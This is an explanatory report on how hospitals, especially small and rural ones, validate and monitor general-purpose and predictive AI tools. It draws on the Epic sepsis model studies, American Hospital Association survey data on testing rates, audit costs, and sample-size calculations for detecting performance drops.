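# Who Should Monitor a General-Purpose AI Model When Small Hospitals Cannot

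## What has to be checked when a hospital uses a general-purpose model?

A general-purpose model is an AI model, such as a large language model, that can do many tasks and is built into many products. Hospitals use these products to draft notes from recorded visits, answer questions about a patient's record, write discharge summaries and translate instructions for patients. The model normally comes from a frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models and supplies them to others, and it usually reaches the hospital through at least one other firm. The developer, the firms in between and the hospital can each introduce faults, and none of them can find or repair every fault alone. Who should check for these faults is therefore an open question, especially for small hospitals, which often lack the staff, data or money to do it.

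### From the developer to the ward

In August and September 2024, ten physicians at UC San Diego Health tried a tool for summarising patient charts before the hospital put it into use. A physician picks notes from a long record, and the tool condenses them into a paragraph or two. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* (Kahl, Frieden and colleagues, 2026) describes its parts. OpenAI supplied the language model, the original GPT-4 of March 2023. The product came from Epic Systems, an EHR vendor, which is a company that sells hospitals their electronic health record (EHR) system, often with AI tools inside it. The tool used one fixed prompt (the written instruction that tells the model what to produce) for every department, and the notes and summary together were limited to 8,192 tokens, or word-pieces.

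| Party | What it supplies | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer (OpenAI) | The language model | The model's general behaviour, by training and releasing a new version |
| EHR vendor (Epic) | The prompt, the choice of note types, the text limit, the screen and the feedback form | All of these, and which model version the tool uses |
| Hospital (UC San Diego Health) | The patient records, the clinicians and the working routine | Whether and where to use the tool, and how clinicians check its output |

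Few of the checks fall to the hospital. Kahl and colleagues suspect that the single prompt caused some of the gaps in the summaries, because emergency physicians and primary care physicians look for different things in a chart. The physicians could report the problem to Epic but could not rewrite the prompt themselves.

Other products divide the work differently. Healthcare IT News' *Mile Bluff clinicians save 7.5 minutes in prep per patient* describes Mile Bluff Medical Center in Wisconsin as a small rural hospital. Google supplied the model for the hospital's search and summary tool, and the EHR vendor MEDITECH built the tool, according to Pulse+IT's *MEDITECH and Google Health collaborate for AI-powered Expanse search and summarisation*. In September 2026 OpenAI began offering hospitals a direct connection between Epic's records and ChatGPT, so the frontier developer also sells the finished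 product.

Duke University Health System instead built its own chart assistant, Scout, on models it reaches through Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (Yeh, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that before Duke opened Scout to 8,306 accounts, it ran a randomised trial and a security review lasting about three months, and routed every prompt and response into its own log system. Duke also has the controls that Epic had in San Diego, and when searches across a patient's whole history proved expensive, Duke replaced that option with a two-year window.

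### Three tasks

The checking falls into three tasks, and a hospital that did only two of them would miss something.

Local validation means that the deployer, the institution using a product, tests it on its own patients and workflow before relying on it. In the San Diego exercise, which was a local validation, the physicians ran the tool on recent records in a test environment and commented on 147 summaries. Two reviewers then sorted the comments and found 71 instances of praise, 46 of missing information, 27 of trouble with the text limit and 5 of false statements. One summary left out a patient's work-up for a kidney transplant, although a note the tool had summarised mentioned the work-up.

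Later checks would probably have missed this. Repeated measurement detects changes in performance, so it would not flag a tool that has consistently dropped facts since its first day. Incident reports depend on a clinician noticing the problem, and a clinician who reads only the summary cannot tell what is missing.

Post-deployment monitoring means repeatedly measuring how a product performs once it is in use. Its main target is drift, a change in performance over time because patients, practice, data or the model itself has changed. Kellogg, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models require a new form of oversight*, give an imagined case. A hospital uses one model for three jobs: summaries of hospital stays, notes from recorded visits, and discharge instructions. Staff occasionally flag missing information in each job, but too rarely to suggest a pattern when each flag is handled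 separately. Someone has to pool the flags to discover that the model drops facts once the input passes a certain length. Adding a step that shortens the input fixes the problem in all three jobs. A test before launch could easily have missed the problem by using shorter charts. Clinical notes do get longer (by 60% over a decade, in research that Kahl and colleagues cite), so a product can pass its first test and begin dropping facts later as the notes lengthen.

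Incident detection means noticing, recording and reporting individual cases in which a product caused or nearly caused harm. In San Diego, a cardiology note recorded "severe" aortic stenosis, a narrowing of the valve through which blood leaves the heart, but the summary described it as moderate, a difference that can change treatment. A physician caught the error during the trial. If an error of this kind occurred once in 500 summaries, though, a test of 147 would miss it about three times in four. Monitoring would include the error in an average, but one wrong word among hundreds of acceptable summaries would hardly change that average. Someone has to record the case and send it to a party that can look for the cause.

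Complaints and reports of serious events are also unlikely to be enough on their own for products this complex, according to Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at Google. In *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health*, they propose that the product's developer track drift and stability while the adopting organisation monitors safety in its own workflow.

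### The Epic sepsis model

Local validation is costly, and a hospital might reasonably ask why it cannot rely on good results from elsewhere. The best-documented answer comes from predictive AI, an older and simpler kind of software that gives a score or class for one defined outcome. In 2018 Epic released a model that scored each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted the model.

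Epic reported an area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) between 0.76 and 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model. This is the probability that the model ranks a patient who has the condition above one who does not, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. In 2021 a University of Michigan team published *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, which found an AUROC of 0.63 across 38,455 hospitalisations at the university's own health system. The model raised alerts in 18% of hospitalisations but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis.

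Much of the gap came from how sepsis was defined. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to that of the federal health agencies and excluded scores that came after a clinician had acted. Singh added that Epic was not wrong in its own analysis. But clinicians want warning of sepsis they have not yet spotted, and Epic's figure did not measure how well the tool provided it.

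The model's performance also varied by hospital. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) collected results for the same sepsis model from nine other hospitals, where the AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. According to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, the model did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once. The researchers thought such models might work best in hospitals with less severely ill patients. That would help many small hospitals, but a hospital can confirm it only by measuring the model's performance.

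Some vendor figures hold up better. For Epic's deterioration index, which predicts intensive care transfer or death, Patel and colleagues found a pooled AUROC of 0.79, against Epic's own 0.80. But among surgical inpatients alone, the AUROC at individual hospitals ranged from 0.72 to 0.85, and a hospital can infer little from an average about where in that range it falls.

Epic began recommending that hospitals train its sepsis model on their own data before clinical use, and it adopted a more widely accepted definition of sepsis onset, according to company documents reported in STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms*. It released the second version in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) evaluated that version on 227,091 encounters at four large health systems in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*.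 They found AUROCs from 0.82 to 0.92, and the new version outperformed the old one at every site.

The new version is clearly better, but its results still varied a great deal. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan had to set the alert at a score of 14 and Emory Healthcare in Georgia at 37, so Michigan would have missed many more patients if it had copied Emory's setting. Between 13% and 26% of the patients flagged at those settings had sepsis. The results also depended on how the researchers measured accuracy. At Michigan, the AUROC was 0.82 when they judged each hospital stay as a whole and 0.75 when they judged each score by whether sepsis followed within four hours.

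All four systems had first tuned the model on data from their own past patients. The study therefore gives no figure for a hospital that cannot do so, as Wong and colleagues acknowledge. Epic told them that 95 organisations, with 731 hospitals, were using the new version in August 2025, while more than 100 organisations were still using the old one.

### What changes when the output is text

Despite the argument about definitions, the sepsis model was fairly easy to check. It gave one number, and some hours or days later the record showed whether the patient had sepsis, so a hospital with an analyst could compare the two. Hospitals also knew that a predictive model's performance tends to fall as patients and practice move away from the population it was trained on. *Moving beyond the benchmarks* (Bielick, Awwad and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that followed four such models across 1.83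 million records for two and a half years and found a gradual decline, most noticeable at one year.

No later event shows whether a chart summary was complete, so a qualified person has to check it against the patient's record. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* reports a study at a Dutch academic hospital in April 2025, in which eight clinicians rated 292 pairs of summaries without knowing which one in each pair a physician had written. The AI summaries were as correct as the physicians' and more concise, but less complete. The two reviewers of each pair both trusted 95.5% of the physicians' summaries and 85.3% of the AI ones. A hospital would have to pay for much of the same reading again each time it wanted to check whether the AI figure still held.

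Signals that are easier to collect lose information. Epic's feedback form in San Diego collected a structured rating, and physicians rated 133 of 208 summaries as positive, but some of those summaries also received written criticism that the rating did not capture. A hospital can also have a second language model grade the first one's output. Kellogg and colleagues include this method in their proposals but warn that the grading model also needs validation and oversight.

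One product also serves many uses. Over 11 months, Duke's staff gave Scout 80,465 tasks with 46,485 distinct prompts, in more than 20 specialties. Many of those prompts must be rewordings of the same request, but they ranged from finding a single fact to drafting a note, and doing well at one is weak evidence of doing well at the other. Duke's randomised trial had covered seven specialties, where Scout cut the time per task by 37.6% and matched the accuracy of ordinary chart review within the margin set in advance. Yeh and colleagues did not measure accuracy again as use spread beyond those seven.

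Developers' own tests cover some of this breadth. OpenAI's *Healthcare organizations can now connect EHR and additional industry data to ChatGPT* (2026) reports that physicians rated responses across 27 clinical uses and found 99.1% of them safe, based on 4,363 ratings. The announcement does not break that figure down by hospital or type of patient, so a rural clinic cannot tell from it how the model would perform there. The company's setup guide, *Using the Epic plugin with ChatGPT and Codex*, calls for hospitals to validate the connection with synthetic test records before going live. This checks whether the right data arrive, but not how well the model summarises that hospital's patient records. The guide also states that clinicians "remain responsible for reviewing the underlying record".

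Drift also takes a different form. Kellogg and colleagues point out that large language models are not trained for one clinical task in one population, so a hospital cannot assume that performance will decay as its patients change. But a model may still behave differently with different patients, in ways that are hard to predict, and its medical knowledge goes out of date. The model can also change all at once when a supplier replaces it with a new version. The GPT-4 that San Diego tested was already about eighteen months old. By late 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 could take in 400,000 tokens, nearly fifty times the limit that had frustrated the physicians. A newer model might well resolve that complaint, but the 147 reviewed summaries would then have come from a product no longer in use.

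Kahl and colleagues expect other hospitals to get similar results from the San Diego tool, because Epic ships the same prompt to all of them. If so, one careful test could expose a bad prompt or a text limit that is too short for every customer, including those too small to run a test. Kellogg and colleagues similarly propose monitoring shared abilities, such as summarising, across all the products that rely on them, with separate checks for the riskiest uses. A shared test would not show whether a particular hospital's notes are unusually long, or whether its clinicians open the original record. It would also go out of date whenever the vendor changed the prompt or the model, and Kellogg and colleagues warn that a hospital may not always know when that has happened.

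## How many hospitals test and monitor the AI they use?

Nearly all the national evidence on this question in the United States comes from one questionnaire. The American Hospital Association, a trade group, sends it to hospitals each year as a supplement on information technology, with funding from the federal health department. The chief executive receives the form, and the person who knows most about the hospital's systems, typically the chief information officer, fills it in. In 2023 the association added questions about predictive AI, including what share of their models hospitals had evaluated on local data.

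### What hospitals reported

Paige Nong of the University of Minnesota and four colleagues published the first national analysis of hospitals' answers in the journal *Health Affairs* in January 2025. *New study analyzes hospitals’ use of AI-assisted predictive tools* (McDill, 2025) reports that 65% of the 2,425 acute-care hospitals in the analysis used predictive models. Among the hospitals that used them, 79% had models from their EHR vendor, 59% had models from another company and 54% had built some themselves. The EHR vendor was the only source for 24% of these hospitals, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*. Of the hospitals using models, 61% had evaluated them for accuracy on local data and 44% for bias.

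Bias here means that a model works less well, or does more harm, for some groups of patients than for others. A model can pass an accuracy test and still be biased. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says* describes an EHR tool at the University of California, San Francisco, that predicted which patients would miss an appointment, so that the clinic could double-book the slot. Clinicians found that the tool based its predictions on ethnicity, financial class and body mass index. If both patients turned up, each would have had less time, and this would have mostly affected the groups that the tool predicted would miss appointments. The health system decided against double-booking and instead offered likely absentees flexible times, telehealth visits and help with transport.

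The 61% and the 44% depend on which answers the analyst counts as testing, because hospitals could choose between all models, most, some, few, none and "don't know". Journalists and researchers have often cited the two figures as evidence that few hospitals test their AI. The headline of Tradeoffs' *Lots of hospitals using AI, few testing for bias* (2025) is typical. Nong and her colleagues themselves wrote, in a passage that MedTech Dive quotes, that 56% of the hospitals "did not report evaluating their deployed models for bias".

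In a federal data brief, *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025) found that 80% of hospitals using predictive AI in 2023 had evaluated at least some of their models for accuracy, and 73% had evaluated some for bias. The shares that had evaluated all or most of their models were 63% for accuracy and 44% for bias. The *Health Affairs* figures therefore almost certainly count only hospitals that evaluated all or most of their models. They support the claim that many hospitals do not test consistently, but not the claim that most never test for bias.

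By 2024 the stricter figures had risen, and Chang and colleagues could also report on monitoring, which the 2023 form had left out. In that year 71% of hospitals used predictive AI in their electronic records. Among those users:

| Type of check | At least some models | All or most models | "Don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 82% | 71% | 15% |
| Bias | 74% | 57% | 21% |
| Evaluation or monitoring after implementation | 79% | 58% | 18% |

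Only about 3% to 5% of hospitals using AI said they ran a given check on none of their models, if the percentages for "don't know" and the other answers are based on the same group of hospitals, as the notes to the brief suggest. The more common problem is that a hospital tests only some of its models, or that its respondent doesn't know.

*A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, a later review of hospital AI, lists 56.9% and then 44% as the share of hospitals that assess bias. The higher figure matches the 2024 survey and the lower one the 2023 survey, so a reader could mistake a change over time for a conflict between studies.

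Hospitals also tend to do either all of the checks consistently or none of them consistently. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) examines the checks at 1,752 hospitals that used predictive models in 2024, including some whose models were outside the record system. Of these hospitals, 46.7% did all three checks for most or all of their models, 32.6% did none of the three that widely, and only about a fifth fell in between. The paper describes the 32.6% as following none of the practices, which is too strong because that group would also include a hospital that had tested a few of its models.

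The split may exist because hospitals with a standing AI committee run every model through the same checks, or because busy respondents ticked the same box all the way down the column.

### Where the gap lies

Chang and colleagues also broke the results down by type of hospital. They do not state a threshold for these figures, but the figures appear to count hospitals that evaluated "all or most models". For accuracy in 2024, the average of independent and system hospitals, weighted by the number of each, is about 70%, which matches the figure for "all or most models" and is well below the 82% for "at least some". The first column below gives the share of all hospitals in the group that used predictive AI, and the others give shares of those users.

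| Type of hospital | Used predictive AI, 2024 | Accuracy, 2023 | Accuracy, 2024 | Bias, 2024 | Monitoring, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 37% | 44% | 41% | 31% | 38% |
| Member of a multi-hospital system | 86% | 66% | 76% | 62% | 62% |
| Critical access | 50% | 59% | 59% | 47% | 47% |
| Not critical access | 80% | 63% | 74% | 60% | 61% |
| Fewer than 100 beds | 59% | 61% | 65% | 52% | 53% |
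| 400 beds or more | 96% | 65% | 74% | 61% | 65% |
| Leading EHR vendor | 90% | 69% | 80% | 64% | 63% |
| Other EHR vendors | 50% | 53% | 52% | 45% | 49% |

Critical access hospitals, which are mostly remote rural hospitals with at most 25 beds, test their AI less than other hospitals do. But size makes less difference than belonging to a hospital system. The share of hospitals that report testing for accuracy is 9 percentage points higher among the largest hospitals than among the smallest, and 35 points higher among system members than among independent hospitals. A small hospital in a system may well report more testing than a mid-sized independent one, although the brief does not break down its results by size and system membership together. Many of the hospitals that use Epic, the leading vendor, are also large or belong to systems, so nobody can tell from these figures how much of the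 28-point difference between vendors' customers comes from the vendor itself.

The gap in accuracy testing widened between 2023 and 2024. The share of hospitals that tested their predictive AI for accuracy rose from 66% to 76% among members of health systems, while it went from 44% to 41% among independent hospitals. The small fall could be chance, since only about 170 independent hospitals in the 2024 sample used predictive AI. The rise among system members is less likely to be chance, and independent hospitals clearly had no similar rise. Critical access hospitals stayed at 59%, while other hospitals gained 11 points. The national improvement therefore came almost entirely from hospitals that already tested more.

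In 2024, about 22% of independent hospitals used predictive AI but did not report testing most of it for accuracy, compared with about 21% of system members. The shares are close because so few independent hospitals used predictive AI at all. System members make up 69% of hospitals in the weighted sample that Everson and colleagues describe, so roughly two-thirds of the hospitals that did not report this testing belonged to a system. A programme aimed only at independent hospitals would miss most of them. Independent hospitals have a stronger claim to outside help, though, because they have no parent organisation to do the work for them.

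Nong told Tradeoffs that hospitals with few resources face "two bad choices". They can use tools they cannot validate, or they can avoid AI and lose whatever benefit it offers. In 2024, most independent hospitals were in effect avoiding predictive AI.

The effect on patients is less clear. Nong did not think her findings showed a major clinical risk, because hospitals have quality and legal teams that oversee clinical care. She worried more about scheduling and billing, where no comparable oversight exists and a model might, for example, send patients to debt collectors sooner. The survey gives this concern some support, since hospitals that used models for billing or outpatient follow-up were less likely to report local evaluation than those that used them to predict inpatient risks.

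Epic's first sepsis model is a reason to worry more about clinical AI. The hospitals that adopted it presumably had quality and legal teams too, yet the Michigan researchers did not publish their results until three years after its release. Some hospitals may have noticed the problem earlier and not said so publicly, but either way, other hospitals got no warning before then.

### How far to trust the answers

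The studies above agree closely, but they all use the same survey, and several share authors. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* (Huang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) is by a separate team, and its figures for 2024 (70.7% for accuracy, 56.9% for bias and 58.1% for monitoring) match the federal ones almost exactly. This confirms the calculations, but not that the hospitals answered correctly, because both teams used the same replies.

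Hospitals probably overstate their use and evaluation of AI models in these surveys. Nong and her colleagues warned that excitement about AI and concern about biased algorithms could have led respondents to exaggerate both. Huang and colleagues made a similar point about social desirability, the tendency to give the answer that looks good. None of the research teams compared the replies with hospitals' own testing records, so the size of the error is unknown.

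The respondent may also be the wrong person to ask. In 2024, 66% of hospitals using predictive AI told the association that a dedicated committee or task force was accountable for evaluating it, 60% named department heads, and only 41% named IT staff. Hospitals could give more than one answer, and three-quarters did. A chief information officer filling in a form about record systems might not know what the cardiology department had tested, which would explain many of the "don't know" answers. Some of those hospitals may therefore do more testing than they reported.

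Some hospitals are also unsure who developed their models. Huang and colleagues found that the share of such hospitals rose from 1.0% in 2023 to 16.8% in 2024. Part of that increase may come from changes to the survey, because in 2023 respondents who did not know whether their hospital used predictive models skipped the later questions. A hospital that cannot name a model's developer would struggle to report a fault in the model.

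The survey response rate was 58% in 2023 and 51% in 2024. Huang and colleagues found that the hospitals that did not respond were smaller, more rural and less often part of a system than those that did. Hospitals of these kinds also report less testing. All the research teams gave extra weight to the small and rural hospitals that responded, but this corrects the national averages only if those hospitals resemble the small and rural hospitals that did not. A small hospital with someone free to complete the survey may also have someone free to check a model, so the true rates for small hospitals could well be lower than the published ones.

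The association asked about evaluation "using data from your hospital or health system", so a rural hospital in a system could truthfully answer yes if its parent had tested a model on pooled data from a dozen sites, even if nobody had looked at the results for the rural site. Pooled testing is much better than none, and it may be the only realistic option for a small site. But the evaluations of Epic's second sepsis model found that different health systems needed very different alert settings, and sites within one system may differ too. Some of system members' 35-point lead over independent hospitals probably reflects testing done elsewhere on their behalf.

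For-profit hospitals, many of which belong to chains, show how much central reporting might affect the results. They reported the highest rates of any group in 2024, at 83% for accuracy, 83% for bias and 81% for monitoring, whereas most other groups had clearly higher rates for accuracy than for the other two. The share of for-profit users with self-developed models also fell from 83% to 43% in one year. Practice seldom changes that fast. The same pattern would appear if a few head offices answered for many hospitals and gave different answers the next year.

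The answers also don't show how good any of the testing was. The association gave "sensitivity or specificity" as an example of a test for accuracy. Sensitivity is the share of true cases a model catches, and specificity is the share of healthy patients it correctly does not flag. The association set no minimum number of patients and did not ask what the hospital did with the result. A hospital that spent an afternoon on fifty charts would count the same as one that ran the study of 227,091 encounters described earlier. Before the survey existed, Nong interviewed leaders at 13 academic medical centres, which are among the best-equipped hospitals in the country. Some had a standing committee that reviewed every tool, while at others a single person decided what to use. Only four of the 13 described any consideration of equity in the process. If practice varies that much among the best-equipped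 hospitals, then hospitals that gave the same survey answer must have done very different amounts of work.

The categories also match the three tasks only loosely. Local validation should come before a hospital relies on a product, but the accuracy question did not specify when the evaluation took place. The monitoring question did not specify how often, so a single review a month after launch would qualify, although it would do little to catch drift. None of the AI questions covered incident detection, so a hospital could report all three checks for every model and still have no way for a nurse to report a harmful error.

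The results cover only non-federal acute care hospitals in the United States, so they leave out independent clinics, where much of American medicine takes place. Everson and colleagues cite a 2024 survey in which 31% of family physicians used AI for clerical work such as drafting messages, but that figure does not measure testing.

### Generative AI

The figures so far concern predictive AI. Products built on general-purpose models fall under the surveys' "generative AI" category, which covers products that produce new text or images and includes ChatGPT and Google Gemini among its examples. Everson and colleagues found that 31.5% of 2,174 hospitals used generative AI inside their electronic records in 2024, and another 24.7% planned to do so within a year. But they reported evaluation results only for predictive models.

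They used those results to examine whether the hospitals that adopted generative AI first were also the ones that checked their predictive models most consistently. Among hospitals that did none of the three checks consistently, 28.2% already used generative AI, compared with 61.1% of those that did one, 55.0% of those that did two and 40.2% of those that did all three. Among hospitals that used generative AI or planned to within a year, those doing all three checks were 12.1 percentage points less likely to be current users than those doing one, after adjusting for other characteristics.

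Everson and colleagues suggest that the hospitals that evaluate AI most thoroughly wait for better evidence before they adopt it. That is plausible, but a survey taken at a single point in time cannot establish it. Adoption also seems to have depended heavily on the record-system vendor, since 48.8% of Epic's customers already used generative AI, compared with 15.6% of Oracle's and 14.3% of MEDITECH's.

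A hospital's record with predictive models is also a poor guide to how it checks generated text. It might routinely compare sepsis scores with diagnoses but have no clinician with time to check generated summaries against patients' charts.

Use has since grown much faster than hospitals had planned. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) analysed replies from 2,203 hospitals to the 2025 survey, which had a 55% response rate. It found that 61% used generative AI inside their electronic records, almost double the share a year earlier. Including products outside the record, the figure was 77%, compared with 69% for predictive AI. The most common use was drafting notes from recorded visits, at 73% of all hospitals. AI was used to write discharge summaries for patients at 34%, to summarise charts when one nurse hands over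 to another at 33%, and to summarise the charts of patients arriving from another place of care at 26%.

In its *2025 AHA Annual Survey Information Technology Supplement* (2025), the American Hospital Association asked hospitals what share of their generative AI tools they had evaluated on local data for accuracy and for bias, and what share they had evaluated or monitored after implementation. Richwine and colleagues do not report the answers, and no other analysis of them seems to have appeared yet. The association sells the data, so another team could publish the results. The American Hospital Association (2026) repeated the question and added agentic AI (software that carries out tasks such as scheduling by itself) to its list of products.

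Even when the answers appear, they will need careful reading, because the form gives "usefulness of generated text" as its example of accuracy. A hospital that asked its doctors whether they liked the summaries could reasonably answer that it had evaluated accuracy. Such a survey can miss real faults. In San Diego, some summaries that physicians rated positively also drew written criticism.

A separate survey asked health-system finance chiefs about governance, the rules and committees an organisation uses to make decisions about AI. Fierce Healthcare's *AI use is common among health systems. Fleshed-out governance is not* reports that 70% had some governance process in the second quarter of 2025, up from 41% in 2024. Only half said they had enough resources to implement AI tools. The 70% is not a measure of how many test their AI, because a committee may require a test of every product or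 may only approve purchases.

Small hospitals lag less in adopting generative AI than they did with predictive AI. After Richwine and colleagues adjusted for characteristics such as system membership and EHR vendor, critical access hospitals were 8.2 percentage points less likely than other hospitals to use predictive AI. For generative AI, the difference was 3.1 points, small enough to be due to chance. Independent hospitals trailed system members by 16 points in using generative AI, compared with 24 points for predictive AI. Many independent hospitals had no predictive models to test in 2024, but as they adopt note-writing and summary tools, more of them will have AI to check.

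## Why can a small hospital not do the checking itself?

Small hospitals face two separate obstacles to checking the AI tools they adopt. They lack resources, meaning staff, software, access to data and money. They also lack cases, and a hospital that treats few patients with a condition cannot tell whether a tool handles that condition well. Money and training can fix the lack of resources but not the lack of cases, because a hospital with 50 sepsis patients a year will still have 50 after it trains its staff.

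Discussions of rural hospitals often treat too few staff and too few patients as one problem. The American Hospital Association's *Closing the Digital Divide*, an e-book sponsored by Microsoft, lists patient volume, technical staff and resources in a single sentence about what rural hospitals lack. The difference matters because a grant programme could solve most of the staffing problem without increasing patient volume.

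### What an evaluation takes

*Considerations in the reliability and fairness audits of predictive models* gives an unusually detailed account of how Stanford researchers checked two models that pick out patients for conversations about end-of-life care. Epic supplied one model and Stanford had built the other. The researchers needed something to compare the predictions with, so they asked doctors whether they would be surprised if a given patient died within one or two years. They gave primary care doctors personally addressed bags of chocolates to encourage replies, and 70 of these doctors gave usable answers for 338 patients.

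The Stanford audit took 344 hours across three care settings, or about two months of one person's full-time work, spread over eight to ten months. The average was 115 hours per setting, including 48 for processing and analysing the data, 24 for asking doctors for their answers, and 24 for organising the chocolates. KFF Health News' *Health Care AI, Intended To Save Money* mistakenly gives 115 hours as the total for the whole audit. The researchers thought they could repeat the work in about 75 hours per setting, since they had already written the code.

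The Stanford team also needed access to data. An employee with special privileges had to extract Epic's predictions from the record system, and several IT teams had to work out which patients belonged to which doctor. Stanford already kept its patient data in a standard research format. A small hospital may not have these staff or data in such a format, so its first audit could well take longer than Stanford's.

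The clearest cost figures for checking generative AI come from Canvas Medical, an EHR vendor that tested its own note-writing tool, Hyperscribe. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026) reports that 20 clinicians spent 919 hours on 823 visits, most of them real. For each visit, they read the transcript and the patient's history, compared several draft notes and wrote down what a good note had to contain. Their time cost about $92,000 at $100 an hour, the rate given in a companion paper, *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026). Producing and scoring about 57,000 test notes cost another $25,000 in computing, or about $3,600 for each of seven versions of the tool.

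A hospital could run a basic check on far fewer than 823 visits, so these figures are closer to the cost of a thorough evaluation by a vendor than to the minimum a hospital could spend. Nobody seems to have published a comparable figure for a small hospital. *Hidden labor, monitoring, and exit burdens after hospital operational AI deployment* (2026) found the same gap in China, where reports from large hospitals gave too little evidence to judge the lifetime cost of AI at a poorer hospital.

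*Eliminating the AI digital divide by building local capacity* (Gulamali, Kim and colleagues, 2025) recommends a core team with a project manager, IT staff, analysts, a clinician who champions the tool and a senior executive who controls a budget. Outside organisations could supply some of these people. Sanford Health, which runs 48 medical centres in the Midwest, has a data analytics team that validates each new AI product, but its head of virtual care told Axios that this work was extremely resource-intensive and hardly sustainable for smaller systems (*Hospitals size up ways to ensure their AI works*).

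Robert Califf, who then headed the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), went further and said he did not know of a single US health system capable of the validation that AI needs. That is hard to reconcile with the four systems that tested Epic's second sepsis model, unless he meant a much more demanding standard. Large systems can do much of this work when they choose to pay for it.

### What rural hospitals do instead

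In the American Hospital Association e-book, rural leaders describe how their hospitals oversaw AI in early 2026. At Iowa Specialty Hospital, a small independent hospital, the cybersecurity team is responsible for most AI oversight, and the chief executive said that on policy they were "essentially at square one". Winona Health in Minnesota handles AI through its ordinary IT governance and had only recently written its first AI policy, which dealt mostly with risk and liability. Schneck Medical Center in Indiana has a more formal system, with an executive committee and yearly revalidation of every AI tool.

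Some small hospitals get their record system through a larger institution, which can help. Iowa Specialty, for example, relies on the University of Iowa's oversight and its evaluations of vendors. Grande Ronde Hospital in Oregon has the same kind of arrangement, but its medical staff president said the host institution sometimes deploys tools without a process for local input. Grande Ronde also needs the host's approval for some tools it wants.

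None of these leaders says how many cases a check includes or what it costs. Microsoft sells AI tools to rural hospitals and one of its employees took part in the discussion, so the e-book is better evidence of who does the work than of how well they do it.

*AI Governance Is No Longer Optional* (Batchelder and Dale, 2026) describes how North Country Hospital, a critical access hospital in northern Vermont, manages without a data science department. Its committee includes clinicians, IT and compliance staff, and an ethicist. Anyone who wants a new tool fills in a request form, and the vendor answers a questionnaire about validation, bias testing and drift. After approval, the hospital requires performance measures, incident reporting, and reviews every year and after major upgrades.

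This is a sensible system, and other small hospitals could copy it cheaply. But the article describes no test of a tool's accuracy on North Country's own patients, so the committee seems to depend on vendors' answers about accuracy. Dale and Batchelder also have an interest in presenting the arrangement well, since Dale co-chairs the committee and Batchelder is principal of the consultancy that sponsored the article.

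Small hospitals have little power to demand better answers. The National Rural Health Association (2026) told the federal health department that rural facilities often lack the expertise to evaluate vendors' claims and the leverage to audit how vendors train their models or negotiate who pays if something goes wrong. The association lobbies for rural funding and has reason to stress these shortages, but the low rates of testing among independent hospitals fit its account.

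Gulamali and colleagues argue that a legal duty to validate AI locally would keep hospitals with few resources from using it. They want governments to pay for technical help first, which they expect would enable these hospitals to assess AI performance themselves. That may well be right for common problems, but for less common ones it depends on how many patients the hospital treats.

### Too few patients

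A hypothetical hospital with 1,000 admissions a year, 5% of them involving sepsis, has 50 sepsis cases a year. Its prediction tool is supposed to catch 80% of these cases, and the hospital wants to know whether that share, called the tool's sensitivity, has fallen.

A few extra missed cases could be bad luck, so the hospital needs enough cases to distinguish a real fall from chance. NIST's *Sample sizes required*, a page in the US standards agency's statistics handbook, covers the standard formula for testing one proportion. The number of cases needed, n, is:

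n = [1.96 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))]² ÷ (p₀ − p₁)²

Here p₀ is the expected sensitivity and p₁ is the lower sensitivity that the hospital wants to detect. The 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5%, counting both apparent rises and apparent falls (the two-sided error). The 0.842 gives the hospital an 80% chance of detecting a fall to p₁ (the power).

For a fall from 80% to 65%, the two square roots are 0.400 and 0.477. The sum in the brackets is 0.784 + 0.402 = 1.186, and its square is about 1.406. Dividing by 0.15², or 0.0225, gives 62.5, so the hospital needs 63 cases, which take about 15 months to arrive. Detecting a fall to 75%, which is a third as large, takes more than eight times as many cases.

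| Fall in sensitivity | Cases needed | One hospital | Twenty hospitals pooled | A tenth of one hospital's patients | A tenth of the pooled patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% to 65% | 63 | 15 months | Just over 3 weeks | 12.6 years | 8 months |
| 80% to 75% | 528 | 10.6 years | 6 months | 106 years | 5.3 years |

Modest falls in performance happen. At the University of Pennsylvania, a routine check found that an algorithm for predicting deaths among cancer patients had become 7 percentage points worse during the covid-19 pandemic, according to KFF Health News. If the invented hospital's sensitivity fell by that much, from 80% to 73%, it would need 274 cases, or about five and a half years, to detect the drop.

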